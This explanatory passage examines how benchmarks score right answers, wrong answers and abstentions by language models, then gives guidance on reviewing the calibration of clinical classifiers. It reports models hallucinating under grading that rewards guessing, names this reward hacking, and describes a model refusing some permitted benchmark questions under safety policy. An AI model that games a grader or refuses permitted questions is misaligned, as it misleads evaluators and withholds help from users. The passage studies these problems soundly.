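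Earlier sections showed that accuracy is proper when a forecaster reports probabilities and the predicted label is the most probable class. It is improper when a model can abstain, as it is with decision thresholds other than one half. Suppose the honest response is "I don't know" whenever the model's best answer is less than 50% likely to be right. If that answer has a 30% chance of being right, the model's expected score is 0.3 if it guesses and 0 if it abstains.

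Kalai and colleagues also checked whether influential tests give credit for abstaining. They examined the tests on two public leaderboards, plus SWE-bench, which consists of software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of expert-level academic questions. Nine of the ten tests gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 5 or 6 points to a fair reply with some problems, such as factual errors or hallucinations (plausible but false statements), and 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer. Some tests outside these ten do credit abstention. In a well-known test of social bias, for example, "I don't know" is the right answer to many questions.

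### Two models on SimpleQA

OpenAI's post compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, the set of obscure factual questions mentioned earlier:

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Right minus wrong | −51 | −4 |

o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as the other model. Per 100 questions, it attempted 51 more, getting 2 more right and 49 more wrong. Ranking it first makes sense only if a wrong answer is less than about a twenty-fifth as bad as a right answer is good.

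Both models give more wrong answers than right ones, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would score better than both on the bottom row. That program would be useless, though many of the answers it withheld would also have been useless.

The comparison doesn't show that grading by accuracy made o4-mini guess, because the two models differ in other ways. Kalai and colleagues give two causes of hallucination, pretraining and grading. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work them out from other facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthday questions. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but developers compete on tests that reward guessing.

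*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that this analysis doesn't show empirically whether a model invents a citation because it can't retrieve the real one or because training rewarded it for never abstaining. The proof establishes which behaviour gets the best score, but experiments are needed to measure what share of current hallucinations results from optimizing for that score.

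### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose changing how the main benchmarks score answers, because they doubt that a few extra hallucination tests would have much influence beside them. Each question would come with a rule. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. If the model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for giving it is

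$$p - (1-p)L,$$

which is positive exactly when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

To set a threshold $t$, the evaluator sets the penalty for a wrong answer to $t/(1-t)$. This is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. The paper gives 2 points for 75%, but its formula gives 3. The threshold is the cost ratio from earlier sections, with a wrong answer as the false alarm and a withheld right answer as the miss.

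Take a model that faces 100 questions. Its best answer has a 95% chance of being right on 40 of them, 60% on another 30, and 20% on the last 30. It could answer everything, only the first 70, or only the first 40:

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Score at $L=1$ | Score at $L=3$ | Score at $L=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all 100 | 62 | 38 | 24 | −52 | −280 |
| Answer the first 70 | 56 | 14 | **42** | 14 | −70 |
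| Answer the first 40 | 38 | 2 | 36 | **32** | **20** |

Accuracy, the number right out of 100, favours answering everything. The penalty of 1 favours the second policy, and the larger penalties favour the third. If the test doesn't state its penalty, the model lacks the information to determine which policy will score best.

Some exams have long penalised wrong answers in this way, including India's entrance exam for engineering colleges and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues mainly add the proposal to state the rule in every prompt. They argue that the choice of threshold then matters less, because a single model can be the best at every stated threshold. Such a model, which they call *behaviourally calibrated*, answers when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold and otherwise abstains. Evaluators can check for this by comparing how often it is right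 and wrong at different thresholds, without asking it for a probability.

A later version of the paper, which *Nature* published in 2026, uses different units. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes the new scoring as 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and $t$ for an abstention. Answering now has an expected score of $p$, so it still beats abstaining only when $p$ is above $t$. The new score is $1-t$ times the old one, plus $t$, so the two always rank models the same way at a single threshold. Their rankings can differ when scores are averaged over several thresholds, as those of net benefit and regret can, because the old units give strict thresholds more weight.

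### How much one penalty reveals

A stated penalty for wrong answers removes the reward for blind guessing, but the resulting score, like others with a single threshold, isn't strictly proper. With a penalty of 3, a model should answer when its confidence is above 75% and abstain when it is below, so the score doesn't distinguish 76% confidence from 99%, or 74% from 1%.

Asking each question at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% sorts a model's responses into four bands of confidence. It also tests consistency, since a model whose confidence stays fixed should never abstain at 75% and then answer at 90%.

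If the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average score in the newer units is strictly proper. Apart from a constant and a factor of two, this average equals the combination of correctness and Brier score that Damani and colleagues used for training.

An evaluator can get the same expected score from one random threshold instead of hundreds. The evaluator asks once for an answer and a confidence, draws the threshold, and counts the answer only if the confidence is above it. However, this method tests the model's stated confidence, which can differ from how the model behaves when it is given explicit penalties.

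Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Ideally, the penalty for a wrong answer would reflect the harm it does, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the user. Chatbot users also seldom state a penalty, so even a model that follows stated penalties perfectly would have to judge how cautious to be in ordinary use. The three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" are also crude. They have no place for a truthful but imprecise answer, such as "sometime in autumn" for a birthday, and they don't distinguish a biography with one wrong date from a worse one with ten.

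### Whether models follow a stated penalty

The *Nature* article tested the proposal on four leading models. According to Moon's summary, all four abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, each scored lower than it would have by always abstaining.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models responded even less to penalties. They stated penalties of up to 100 points and tested models on Humanity's Last Exam and two other question sets. A penalty of 100 makes answering worthwhile only above 99% confidence, but the models still answered almost every question. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

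The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, discarding answers when the model's stated confidence fell below it. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised the scores of all ten models. Averaged over penalties of 10 or more, and adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.69 to −0.004 and Gemini-3-Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. Since the models rarely abstained by themselves, most of this gain came from discarding answers, which can only lower ordinary accuracy. An intervention can therefore make a model more useful under a stated penalty while making it look worse on a leaderboard. But none of the ten models reached zero, the score for always abstaining, because their stated confidence was too high for this method to work well. Gemini-3-Flash's stated confidence, for example, averaged 89%.

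A prompt's wording can affect how often a model abstains more than the confidence threshold it states. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a prompt that worked for GPT-4o hardly affected Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%. Of 20 paraphrases written by another model, 13 produced abstention rates above 80% at a threshold of 100%. *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) reports that merely praising caution reduced confident errors in one open model.

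#### Abstaining more without following the rule

Moon separated the effect of wording from that of the threshold. He tested 12 versions of four small open models, taken from three stages of their training, on 500 short factual questions. Some prompts included only the scoring rule. Others added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". These are the average abstention rates:

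| Prompt | No rule | $t$ = 50% | $t$ = 75% | $t$ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line greatly increased abstention, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% did not increase it. An evaluator who tested only the 75% threshold with the extra line would have seen 91% abstention and might have concluded that the models were following the rule closely.

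Models that abstained on over 90% of questions could still have been following the rule if they gave nearly all their answers less than a 50% chance of being right. Moon therefore also told the models the probability that a proposed answer was right and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 0 means the threshold had no effect and 1 means the models followed it exactly, they averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention on real questions by only about 3 percentage points.

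Applying a threshold outside the model worked better in some conditions. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was right, recalibrated the resulting probability, and kept the answer only if the probability was above the threshold. This kept 46% of answers at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. It clearly beat the "I abstain" line at the 50% threshold, although the recalibration had used labels from the same questions. When he recalibrated on one set of questions and tested on harder questions about less popular subjects, the method could score worse than always abstaining. Recalibration has the same weakness in ordinary classifiers.

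Developers had mostly trained the models in these experiments for other kinds of grading, so the results don't show that stated penalties would fail as an incentive. But attempts to train models to follow the rule have had mixed results. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model on prompts with thresholds of 50% and 90%. It then answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, a more lenient threshold that it hadn't seen in training. At a 75% threshold, asking for a reply of a few words raised the share it answered from 1% to more than 90%. A second version, trained on four thresholds, answered less as the threshold rose, with 64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, but the same request still led it to answer questions it would otherwise have declined.

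Moon's models were much smaller than the leading ones, which did respond to the threshold in the *Nature* experiment. Developers may also be able to train models to do this more successfully than he could. Until they do, an evaluator should test at least two thresholds in the same format and check that models abstain more often as the threshold rises.

### Confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

Another approach is to ask for a confidence with every answer, as the 2,500-question benchmark Humanity's Last Exam does. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a large group of contributors describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) as a response to models scoring above 90% on older tests. The benchmark's main score is accuracy, but it also reports a calibration error for the stated confidence.

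In mid-2025, every reported accuracy on the exam was below 30%, and most models had calibration errors above 70%. The high calibration errors followed almost directly from the low accuracies, because a very confident model's calibration error is close to its error rate.

Kalai and colleagues object to using calibration error as a measure of hallucination, and give two extreme cases. A model that is always wrong but always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. A model that is always right but states 0% confidence has the largest error possible, although it never hallucinates. Here are both, with two more for comparison. The last column is the share of right answers minus the Brier score:

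| Model | Calibration error | Brier score | Correctness minus Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong, states 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always right, states 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always wrong, states 100% | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Always right, states 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The objection is correct, and replacing calibration error with the Brier score would not resolve it. As in training, the Brier score alone can reward a model for giving bad answers and reporting low confidence in them.

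Adding correctness to the Brier score gives the first two models the same score. The tie makes sense for users who act on stated confidence, since they would ignore every answer from either model. But some users disregard warnings about low confidence, and Kalai and colleagues argue that withholding doubtful answers from them may be better.

Brier scores can also rank language models in the wrong order, because each model forecasts whether its own answers are right, whereas models on an ordinary test set all forecast the same events. A model that is right 5% of the time and always reports 5% confidence has a Brier score of 0.0475. One that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence has a worse score, 0.25, although both are perfectly calibrated and the second is right ten times as often. Subtracting each model's Brier score from its accuracy gives 0.0025 for the first and 0.25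 for the second, which puts them in the right order.

In Wang and colleagues' results on Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-nano had a better Brier score than Gemini-3-Flash (0.33 against 0.49, where lower is better). But the researchers also discarded each model's least confident answers step by step and averaged the accuracy of the remaining answers at each step. By this measure, Gemini-3-Flash scored 0.53 and GPT-5-nano only 0.18. A user who could check only the most confident answers would do much better with Gemini-3-Flash.

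### What developers and testers report in 2026

Many rankings still lead with accuracy, but some tests of factual knowledge now also penalize errors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* has 6,000 questions in six domains. It reports the share of right answers, a rate for how well models avoid hallucination, and an index that balances the two. In one 2026 ranking, GPT-6 Astra led the index with 44, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 43, while Fable 5.1 led on accuracy with 67%. An earlier model, Claude Fable 5, came first on both accuracy and the index but only 15th at avoiding hallucination, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on its release. Its wide knowledge evidently made up for the times it answered when it should have abstained.

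Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives both more right and more wrong answers. Its accuracy is therefore higher, but its net score, which Anthropic also reports, is slightly lower.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic report, defines the net score as right answers minus wrong ones. Each wrong answer therefore carries a penalty of 1, which rewards any answer that is more than 50% likely to be right. On a set of hard factual questions, Claude Mythos Preview was right 60.1% of the time, unsure 12.9% and wrong 27.0%, for a net score of 33. With a penalty of 3, the same replies would score −21. A positive net score is therefore weak evidence that a model abstains often enough on questions where errors do serious harm. The model might have abstained more if it had been told the penalty was 3, so the −21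 is not quite fair to it.

The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI's hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2% with GPT-6 Astra. This drop could come from more knowledge, more abstention, or both. A model that never answered would have a hallucination rate of zero, so the rate is informative only alongside the shares of correct answers and abstentions on the same test.

It also matters what the errors are a share of. The two models from the SimpleQA comparison show how much the choice can change the result:

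| Wrong answers as a share of | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 75% | 26% |
| Questions attempted | 76% | 54% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 99% | 33% |

A model's wrong answers can be counted as a share of all questions, of the questions it answered, or of the questions it didn't answer correctly. OpenAI's post uses the first rate. The second suits a user who sees only the answers a model gives. The third measures how often the model guesses when it doesn't have the right answer, but it can make a knowledgeable model look bad, since a model that gets 99 of 100 questions right and answers the other one wrong has a rate of 100%. If a developer publishes the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, readers can calculate all three rates, as well as the score under any penalty for wrong answers.

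A model's measured abstention rate depends on how the grader identifies abstentions. In Moon's experiments, a language model that judged the content of each reply classified 20% of one model's replies as abstentions. A simple program that looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence counted 1% of them.

Models also decline for reasons other than uncertainty. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests in which Claude Fable 5 refused some questions because of Anthropic's safety policies. It refused 9% of Humanity's Last Exam and still scored 53%, a record at the time. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI passed the refused questions to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the combined score of 93.18% ranked second. When Vals AI counted the refusals as failures instead, the score fell to 55.56%, which ranked 94th. Neither score measures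 how well Fable 5 recognises what it doesn't know, so a test of abstention should count safety refusals separately from replies of "I don't know".

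## Reviewing a high-stakes classifier that reports accuracy

People who review a classifier often receive its accuracy but nothing about the quality of its probabilities. If the model will guide high-stakes decisions, they need to ask the developer for more. One file listing each forecast, the outcome, and the person's subgroup is enough for most of the checks below.

### How common the problem is

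Flores and colleagues surveyed papers from ICML (general machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability), and CHIL (health). Among papers with a yes-or-no classifier, 55.8% at ICML and 61.3% at FAccT reported accuracy. At CHIL only 33.6% did, while 78.8% reported the C-index. Few papers at any of the three used proper scores such as the Brier score or log loss.

The researchers used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to pick out the papers that involved a binary classifier and list their metrics. They then rechecked those papers with a stronger model, which confirmed the overall pattern. They checked only "a handful" of papers by hand, but found the labels for accuracy and the C-index reliable, so the main result is probably about right.

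The figures for proper scores are rougher. Haiku was instructed to look for the Brier score, but the counts came from a final summary whose list of allowed metric names omitted it. The paper also states the result in two ways. One passage seems to put the Brier score below 15% and log loss below 5%, while another puts proper scores as a group below 15% overall and below 5% at ICML. The survey doesn't show how many papers were wrong to use accuracy, since some may have needed only labels.

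Calibration results are also often missing for models already in clinical use. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a systematic review, found calibration assessments for only a third of the implemented models. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 independent tests of prediction tools from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. Most of the tests didn't report calibration measures.

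### What clinical guidance recommends

The review of 32 performance measures by Van Calster and colleagues gives the most direct guidance on what to ask for. The recommended items below are the four essentials listed in the published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025). The other ratings come from the earlier preprint.

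| Measure | Advice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| C-index | Recommended | Measures how well the model ranks people by risk |
| Calibration plot | Recommended | Reveals where forecasts are too high or too low |
| Net benefit, with a decision curve | Recommended | Weighs the two errors by their costs |
| Plot of forecasts for people with and without the event | Recommended | Gives insight into the model's behaviour |
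| Brier score, log loss | Acceptable, not essential | Combine ranking and calibration in one number |
| Expected calibration error | Acceptable, not essential | Hides the direction of the errors |
| Accuracy | Inadvisable | Improper at clinically relevant thresholds |

Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, the ovarian-tumour model, on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. There were 23% more malignant tumours than the model's probabilities implied. Recalibration improved the Brier score from 0.133 to 0.118, but accuracy at the 10% threshold fell from 79% to 69%.

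The fall in accuracy was harmless. At that threshold, the recalibrated model correctly flagged about 13 more women with cancer and wrongly flagged about 105 more with benign tumours. If a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation, the extra cancers found slightly outweigh the extra false alarms, and net benefit rises from 0.443 to 0.444. A reviewer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the better-calibrated model.

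The guidance is about evaluating a single model, where separate measures of ranking and calibration are more informative, so it rates the Brier score as optional. Van Calster and colleagues consider overall scores more useful for comparing models. Reviewers usually have at least one comparison to make, such as between a model before and after recalibration, so they should also ask for a strictly proper score.

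### A falls model that failed in a new region

*Development and external validation of the eFalls tool* (Archer, Relton and colleagues, 2024) describes a model for general practices in the UK. It estimates the chance that someone aged 65 or over will go to an emergency department or be in hospital with a fall or fracture within a year. The researchers fitted the model to the records of 660,417 people in Wales, 4.9% of whom had such an event. A separate team then tested it on 81,685 people in and around Bradford, in northern England, 2.9% of whom had one.

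The model ranked people better in Bradford than in Wales, with a C-index of 0.82 compared with 0.72. But its probabilities were far too high, adding up to about 5,500 events when only 2,389 happened. Clinical users had decided beforehand that the relevant thresholds for action were between 10% and 25%. Throughout that range, using the model in Bradford was no better than offering help to nobody.

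Accuracy would have done little to reveal poor calibration. Always predicting "no fall" would have been right for 95.1% of people in Wales and 97.1% in Bradford. The model's accuracy was probably similar, because it likely gave few people a fall risk above 50%.

Archer and colleagues think the overestimates were likely due to the higher rate of falls in Wales. That can't be the whole explanation, because the average forecast in Bradford was about 6.8%, well above the actual rate in either region. In the Bradford records, 12.0% of people were in the severely frail category, compared with 3.4% in Wales. The two regions use different systems of medical codes, so part of this difference may come from record-keeping rather than people's health.

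Recalibration to the Bradford data corrected the average forecast and made the model worth using at thresholds up to 18%. However, the researchers tested the recalibrated model on the same people they had used to adjust it. A single adjustment for the whole region also left large differences between general practices. For a new practice, the 95% prediction interval for the ratio of actual to expected events ran from 0.48 to 2.16, so a practice could plausibly have about half or twice as many events as forecast.

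Archer and colleagues still conclude that eFalls "has good predictive performance" and recommend using the original version, with local recalibration where possible. The C-index supports this if performance means ranking. But for a practice that would offer help at a risk of 10%, the Bradford results are a strong reason to recalibrate the model and test it again before using it.

### What EU law requires developers to declare

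The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in credit scoring, policing and medical devices. Article 15 requires the instructions for use to declare a system's levels of accuracy and "the relevant accuracy metrics". Article 13 requires them to include, where appropriate, the system's performance for the specific groups it will be used on.

Neither article mentions calibration. The Act doesn't define accuracy as the share of correct labels, so a developer could declare a Brier score or a calibration plot, but neither article specifically requires one. A declaration that complies with the Act may therefore leave out what a reviewer most needs to know about the probabilities.

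These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring and in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A reviewer should check which dates now apply.

### A review of 2,000 cases

Suppose a hospital is considering a model that predicts which patients will develop a serious infection after surgery. The developer reports an accuracy of 93.8% on 2,000 patients. On request, the developer also sends the forecasts and outcomes:

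| Forecast | Patients | Expected infections | Actual infections | Actual rate | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,700 | 34 | 34 | 2% | 1.4% to 2.8% |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 60 | 30% | 24% to 37% |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 70 | 70% | 60% to 78% |
| All | 2,000 | 164 | 164 | 8.2% | |

#### Compare accuracy with always naming the commonest class

Of the 2,000 patients, 1,836 had no infection, so always predicting "no infection" would have been right 91.8% of the time. The model was right for 1,876 patients, or 93.8%, which is two percentage points better. The standard error of this difference is about half a point, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

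All 40 extra correct labels come from the 100 patients with a 90% forecast. Separating patients with a 2% risk from those with a 30% risk adds nothing to accuracy, because both groups get the label "no infection".

#### Ask how people will use the probabilities

The reviewer should find out who will see the forecasts, what actions they will take, and at what probability they will take each one. If staff need only a label, and both kinds of error are equally bad, the comparison above may be enough. But suppose nurses in this hospital would order an extra blood test at a risk of 10%, doctors would start strong antibiotics at 25%, and surgeons would operate again only at 80%.

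The choice of measure also depends on whether the hospital can act on every patient above a threshold. Flores and colleagues distinguish independent decisions from those with a fixed quota. If a ward has 100 monitored beds, staff might give them to the 100 patients with the highest forecasts, 70 of whom would develop an infection. Recalibration wouldn't change who got a bed as long as it kept the patients in the same order. For such decisions, the share of the top 100 who develop an infection is a suitable measure, and calibration matters much less.

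#### Check calibration by risk band and subgroup

The model's probabilities add up to 164, the number of infections that occurred, so the forecasts are right on average. The expected calibration error is also low, at 0.02, because 85% of patients are in the lowest band, where the forecasts are correct.

The errors are in the two upper bands, where doctors are most likely to act. Patients with a forecast of 20% have a 30% rate of infection, and those with a forecast of 90% have a 70% rate. Both forecasts fall well outside the intervals in the table. The first is too low and the second too high, so the errors cancel in the total.

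Even in the lowest band, the forecasts could be wrong for some groups of patients. Suppose 100 of the band's 1,700 patients have diabetes, and 10 of them develop an infection, compared with 24 of the other 1,600. The band's overall rate is still 2%, but the rate is 10% for patients with diabetes and 1.5% for the rest. Nurses who test only when the forecast is at least 10% would not test these patients with diabetes. Ten infections are too few for a precise estimate, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 17%, but the forecasts implied only two.

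A subgroup check has to cover the probabilities themselves. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, audited Epic's newer sepsis model by age, sex, race and ethnicity. They reported each group's sepsis rate, typical score and C-index, and found no major differences beyond those associated with the sepsis rate. These results are useful evidence about ranking, but the C-index stays the same if every forecast in a group is twice the true risk, so the audit should also include a calibration plot for each large group.

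The reviewer should choose the subgroups before seeing the results, because with enough small groups some will look miscalibrated by chance.

#### Ask for a strictly proper score

The reviewer can now compare the model with a recalibrated version that reports 2%, 30% and 70%, and with a constant forecast of 8.2%:

| Forecasts | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 8.2% | 91.8% | 0.0753 | 0.284 |
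| Original model | 93.8% | 0.0512 | 0.185 |
| Recalibrated model | 93.8% | 0.0482 | 0.175 |

The original model clearly beats the constant forecast, so it is worth repairing. Recalibration improves both proper scores but does not change accuracy, because no forecast crosses one half.

The improvement of 0.0030 in the Brier score is slightly overstated because the forecasts were recalibrated and scored on the same patients' outcomes. On new patients with the same underlying risks, the expected improvement would be about 0.0026. The developer should confirm the improvement on patients not used for recalibration.

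Expected calibration error can't replace these scores, because here it is zero for both the constant forecast and the recalibrated model. Van Calster and colleagues nevertheless list it as strictly proper in their preprint.

#### Work out the costs at the real thresholds

The Brier score averages over all thresholds, while this hospital has three. Here are the costs per 2,000 patients if the costs of a false alarm and a miss add up to 1, as before. The 50% threshold is included for comparison with accuracy:

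| Threshold | Act on nobody | Act on everybody | Original model | Recalibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (blood test) | 147.6 | 183.6 | 47.6 | 47.6 |
| 25% (antibiotics) | 123.0 | 459.0 | 78.0 | 68.0 |
| 50% | 82.0 | 918.0 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| 80% (operation) | 32.8 | 1,468.8 | 42.8 | 32.8 |

For blood tests, the original model is as good as the recalibrated one, because both lead nurses to test the same 300 patients. The hospital could use the original model unchanged for this purpose, provided the subgroup check finds no serious problems.

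For antibiotics, the original model leads doctors to treat only the top 100 patients. Recalibration raises the middle band's forecast to 30%, so doctors treat another 200, of whom 60 have an infection. At a threshold of 25%, a miss is three times as bad as a needless treatment, so catching those 60 infections is worth 180 needless treatments, and only 140 occur. Yet the share of correct decisions falls from 93.8% to 89.8%, as it did for ADNEX.

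For deciding whether to operate, the original model is worse than no model. Surgeons who trusted the 90% forecasts would operate on 100 patients, 30 of them needlessly. An 80% threshold means a needless operation is four times as bad as a missed one, so the harm to those 30 outweighs the benefit to the other 70. With the recalibrated model, surgeons would operate on nobody, because no group has a risk above 80%.

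A reviewer could therefore approve the model for blood tests, require recalibration before doctors use it for antibiotics, and reject it for decisions about operations, even though the reported accuracy is the same in all three cases.

#### Repeat the test on local data

The developer's 2,000 patients may differ from the hospital's own. Suppose infections are half as common locally in every band, so that the rates are 1%, 15% and 35%:

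| | Developer's patients | Local patients |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the original model | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| Accuracy of always predicting "no infection" | 91.8% | 95.9% |
| Brier score of the original model | 0.0512 | 0.0480 |
| Brier score of always reporting the average rate | 0.0753 | 0.0393 |

The model's accuracy and Brier score both look better at the local hospital, but only because infections are rarer there. The model now does worse than a constant forecast on both measures. Reviewers should recalculate the simple baselines at every site instead of comparing a local score with the developer's.

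Patel and colleagues found similar gaps between advertised and local performance, measured by the C-index. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 for the original version of its sepsis model, but independent tests averaged 0.65. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a model silently first, with the software calculating forecasts for real patients but staff not acting on them. Hospitals should then set their own thresholds by net benefit.

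A threshold that works at one hospital can also fail at another. Wong and colleagues tested the newer sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set its alert threshold at a score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37, although each had tuned the model to its own past patients. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get many more false alarms than it expected, or miss many more cases.

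The local test needs enough patients to be informative. Van Calster and colleagues cite early recommendations of at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome category. At the local infection rate of 4.1%, that means roughly 2,400 to 4,900 patients. A small hospital may have to pool its data with similar hospitals and check whether the results differ between them.

A silent test also helps because the forecasts can't influence the outcomes. Once staff act on a model, good calibration becomes harder to interpret. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can harm patients even if its discrimination or calibration is good after deployment, because some forecasts are self-fulfilling. For example, doctors might withhold a useful treatment from patients with a poor predicted chance of survival. If those patients then die, the forecasts look correct. To find out whether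 the model helps patients, the hospital would have to compare outcomes with and without it, ideally in a randomised trial.
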